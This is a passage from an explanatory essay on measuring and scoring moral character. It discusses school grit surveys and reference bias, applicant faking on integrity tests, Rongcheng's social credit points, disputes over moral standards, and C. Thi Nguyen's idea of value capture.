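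The two psychologists objected mainly to how the measures would be used. *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students' "Non-Cognitive" Skills* (2015), a statement from the American Educational Research Association, reports that a few survey questions can predict education, income and crime years later. But the psychologists found little or no evidence that governments should compare schools this way, and much evidence that such comparisons would mislead. They also advised against using the measures to hire or dismiss teachers. KUER (2015) reports that Duckworth also warned that teachers might press students to misrepresent themselves to make the school look better. The following year, with a national test about to include questions on grit, she wrote that she feared she had contributed to "high-stakes character assessment", according to Slate (2016).

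Comparisons of students' self-ratings can mislead even when every student answers honestly. A student who does homework four nights a week may feel diligent at a relaxed school and lazy at a demanding one. Lira et al. (2022) found this pattern, called reference bias, in three studies of 229,685 adolescents. Students whose peers did better academically rated their own self-regulation lower and held themselves to higher standards. Task-based tests of self-regulation didn't show the effect. A government that ranked schools by these self-ratings could therefore punish a school for raising its students' standards, and audits wouldn't help because the students' answers were honest.

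### Testing job applicants for honesty

Employers have more experience than schools with high-stakes moral tests. Many use personality questionnaires, and some use integrity tests, which ask about attitudes to theft or past misconduct. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) combined studies that compared job applicants with people who had nothing at stake. The applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, enough to put the average applicant ahead of roughly two-thirds of the other group. As with Medicare's risk scores, subtracting the average difference wouldn't fully correct this, because some applicants exaggerate more than others. On an integrity test, the least honest applicants may exaggerate the most.

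Integrity tests predict misconduct to some extent. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2012) found a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that employees later reported themselves, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records. Records miss a lot of misconduct, which would lower the second figure. The first may be too high, because someone who admits to bad behaviour on the test is also likely to admit to it afterwards.

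Forced-choice tests try to make faking harder. Applicants choose whether "I keep my promises" or "I am patient with difficult people" describes them better, instead of saying whether they keep their promises. Both statements sound good, so a faker can't just pick the flattering one. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) reviewed studies of such tests in high-stakes settings and found little score inflation on average, though more on traits that obviously mattered for the job.

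With simple scoring, the format can't measure how good a person is overall. Each choice that adds a point for one virtue withholds it from another, so everyone gets the same total. An honest, patient person and a dishonest, impatient one can give identical answers. Newer statistical models recover some of the differences between people, but they depend on how the test-maker matches the statements. An applicant who knows the employer cares most about honesty can still choose the honest-sounding statement each time.

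### Points for good deeds in Rongcheng

The Chinese city of Rongcheng has scored conduct more openly. Simina Mistreanu described its scheme in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018). Each adult started with 1,000 points. Residents lost 5 points for a traffic ticket, gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, and could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. High scorers got small benefits, such as cheaper heating and deposit-free public bicycle rentals.

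Many foreign reports treated such schemes as a single national score for every citizen, which China does not have. Zeyi Yang explained in *China just announced a new social credit law* (2022) that schemes like Rongcheng's had very little impact and that the government never extended them to whole provinces or the country. Most of what officials call social credit concerns financial reliability and whether businesses and individuals obey regulations and court orders.

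The standard defences work fairly well when a list like Rongcheng's is used to score conduct. An official can check a traffic ticket or a charity's receipt, and residents know what each act earns. Using the list to score character raises Bénabou and Tirole's problem, because a resident may volunteer to help others, to get the heating discount, or to have the neighbours see the score. Small rewards reduce this uncertainty about motives but don't remove it. The officials who award the points may also have their own reasons to raise or lower someone's score, as Colombia's local officials did.

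### When people dispute the standard

To train a model, a bank can wait to see who repays, but a decision-maker scoring moral quality has to ask people for their judgement, and people disagree. Yang reports that one Rongcheng resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly distributing letters online about a medical dispute. The city counted this as bad conduct, though someone else might consider it courageous.

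Suppose a woman reports her brother to the police for tax fraud, and 100 people judge the act. Sixty put honesty first and approve, while 40 put loyalty first and disapprove. A model trained on the majority view will label the act good. More data would allow a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't reduce it, and a different panel could reverse the label for the same act. The model's accuracy would therefore measure its agreement with whichever panel the decision-maker chose.

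The disagreement between the two standards affects the defences too. If a rule rewards people for reporting relatives, and it leads 100 people to report who would otherwise have kept quiet, Miller and colleagues' measure of improvement is positive by the first standard and negative by the second. An audit can confirm that the reports were true, and a causal experiment can show that the rule produced them, but neither can establish whether more reports are desirable.

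A decision-maker can score only acts that nearly everyone agrees are right or wrong, such as returning a lost wallet or committing fraud, but this leaves out much of what people mean by a good life. Alternatively, the decision-maker can publish a separate score for each moral standard, but then an employer or a court has to decide which score to use.

A score can also reduce the disagreement by changing what people value. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Some schools had focused on academic research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities. Then a magazine began ranking them all by one formula. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their own missions. Much like a self-fulfilling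 prediction, the ranking helped create the common standard it was supposed to reflect.

### When the score becomes the aim

The schools may only have been responding to incentives, but many of their applicants changed what they wanted. They set out to get into the highest-ranked school instead of asking what kind of lawyer they hoped to be. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone has rich or still-developing values, finds a simplified version of them in their surroundings, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. One example is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

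Standard models of strategic classification leave this out because they hold people's preferences fixed, so a score matters to people only for what it gets them. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 70, an applicant who starts at 65 gives up 0.2 for each point and stops at 70. If the applicant comes to value each point at 0.25 for its own sake, the best response is to continue to 100. A lottery would no longer discourage this, because it reduces the reward that points can bring, and the applicant wants the points themselves. Abolishing the reward might not help either. Nguyen reports that governments became eager to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, although no reward depended on it.

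Performative prediction can describe such a change more easily, since a distribution map records what people do without assuming why. But the basic map depends only on the current score, and values that people picked up from an earlier score may outlast it. A low performative risk wouldn't rule out this problem, because people who all pursue the same number may be easier to predict than people who pursue different ideas of goodness.

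Asking people about their values may not reveal value capture either. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. Someone might sincerely say that honesty matters most and then check their honesty score to see whether they have been honest.

Mill compared virtue with money because people first want each as a means to something else and then come to want it for its own sake. Someone who makes a habit of doing good deeds for points might come to care about the people they help, or about the points themselves. They would keep earning points either way, so the score can't distinguish the two outcomes. The difference would appear when a neighbour needed help that earned no points. A researcher could observe what people do in such cases, but only if those people didn't expect it to affect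 their scores.

Nguyen doesn't object to using a metric as a tool, as long as the person using it is free to revise or abandon it. For example, someone can aim at a daily step count for a few months and drop the target if they don't feel healthier. Someone whose job or loan depends on a moral score has much less freedom to revise or abandon that target.
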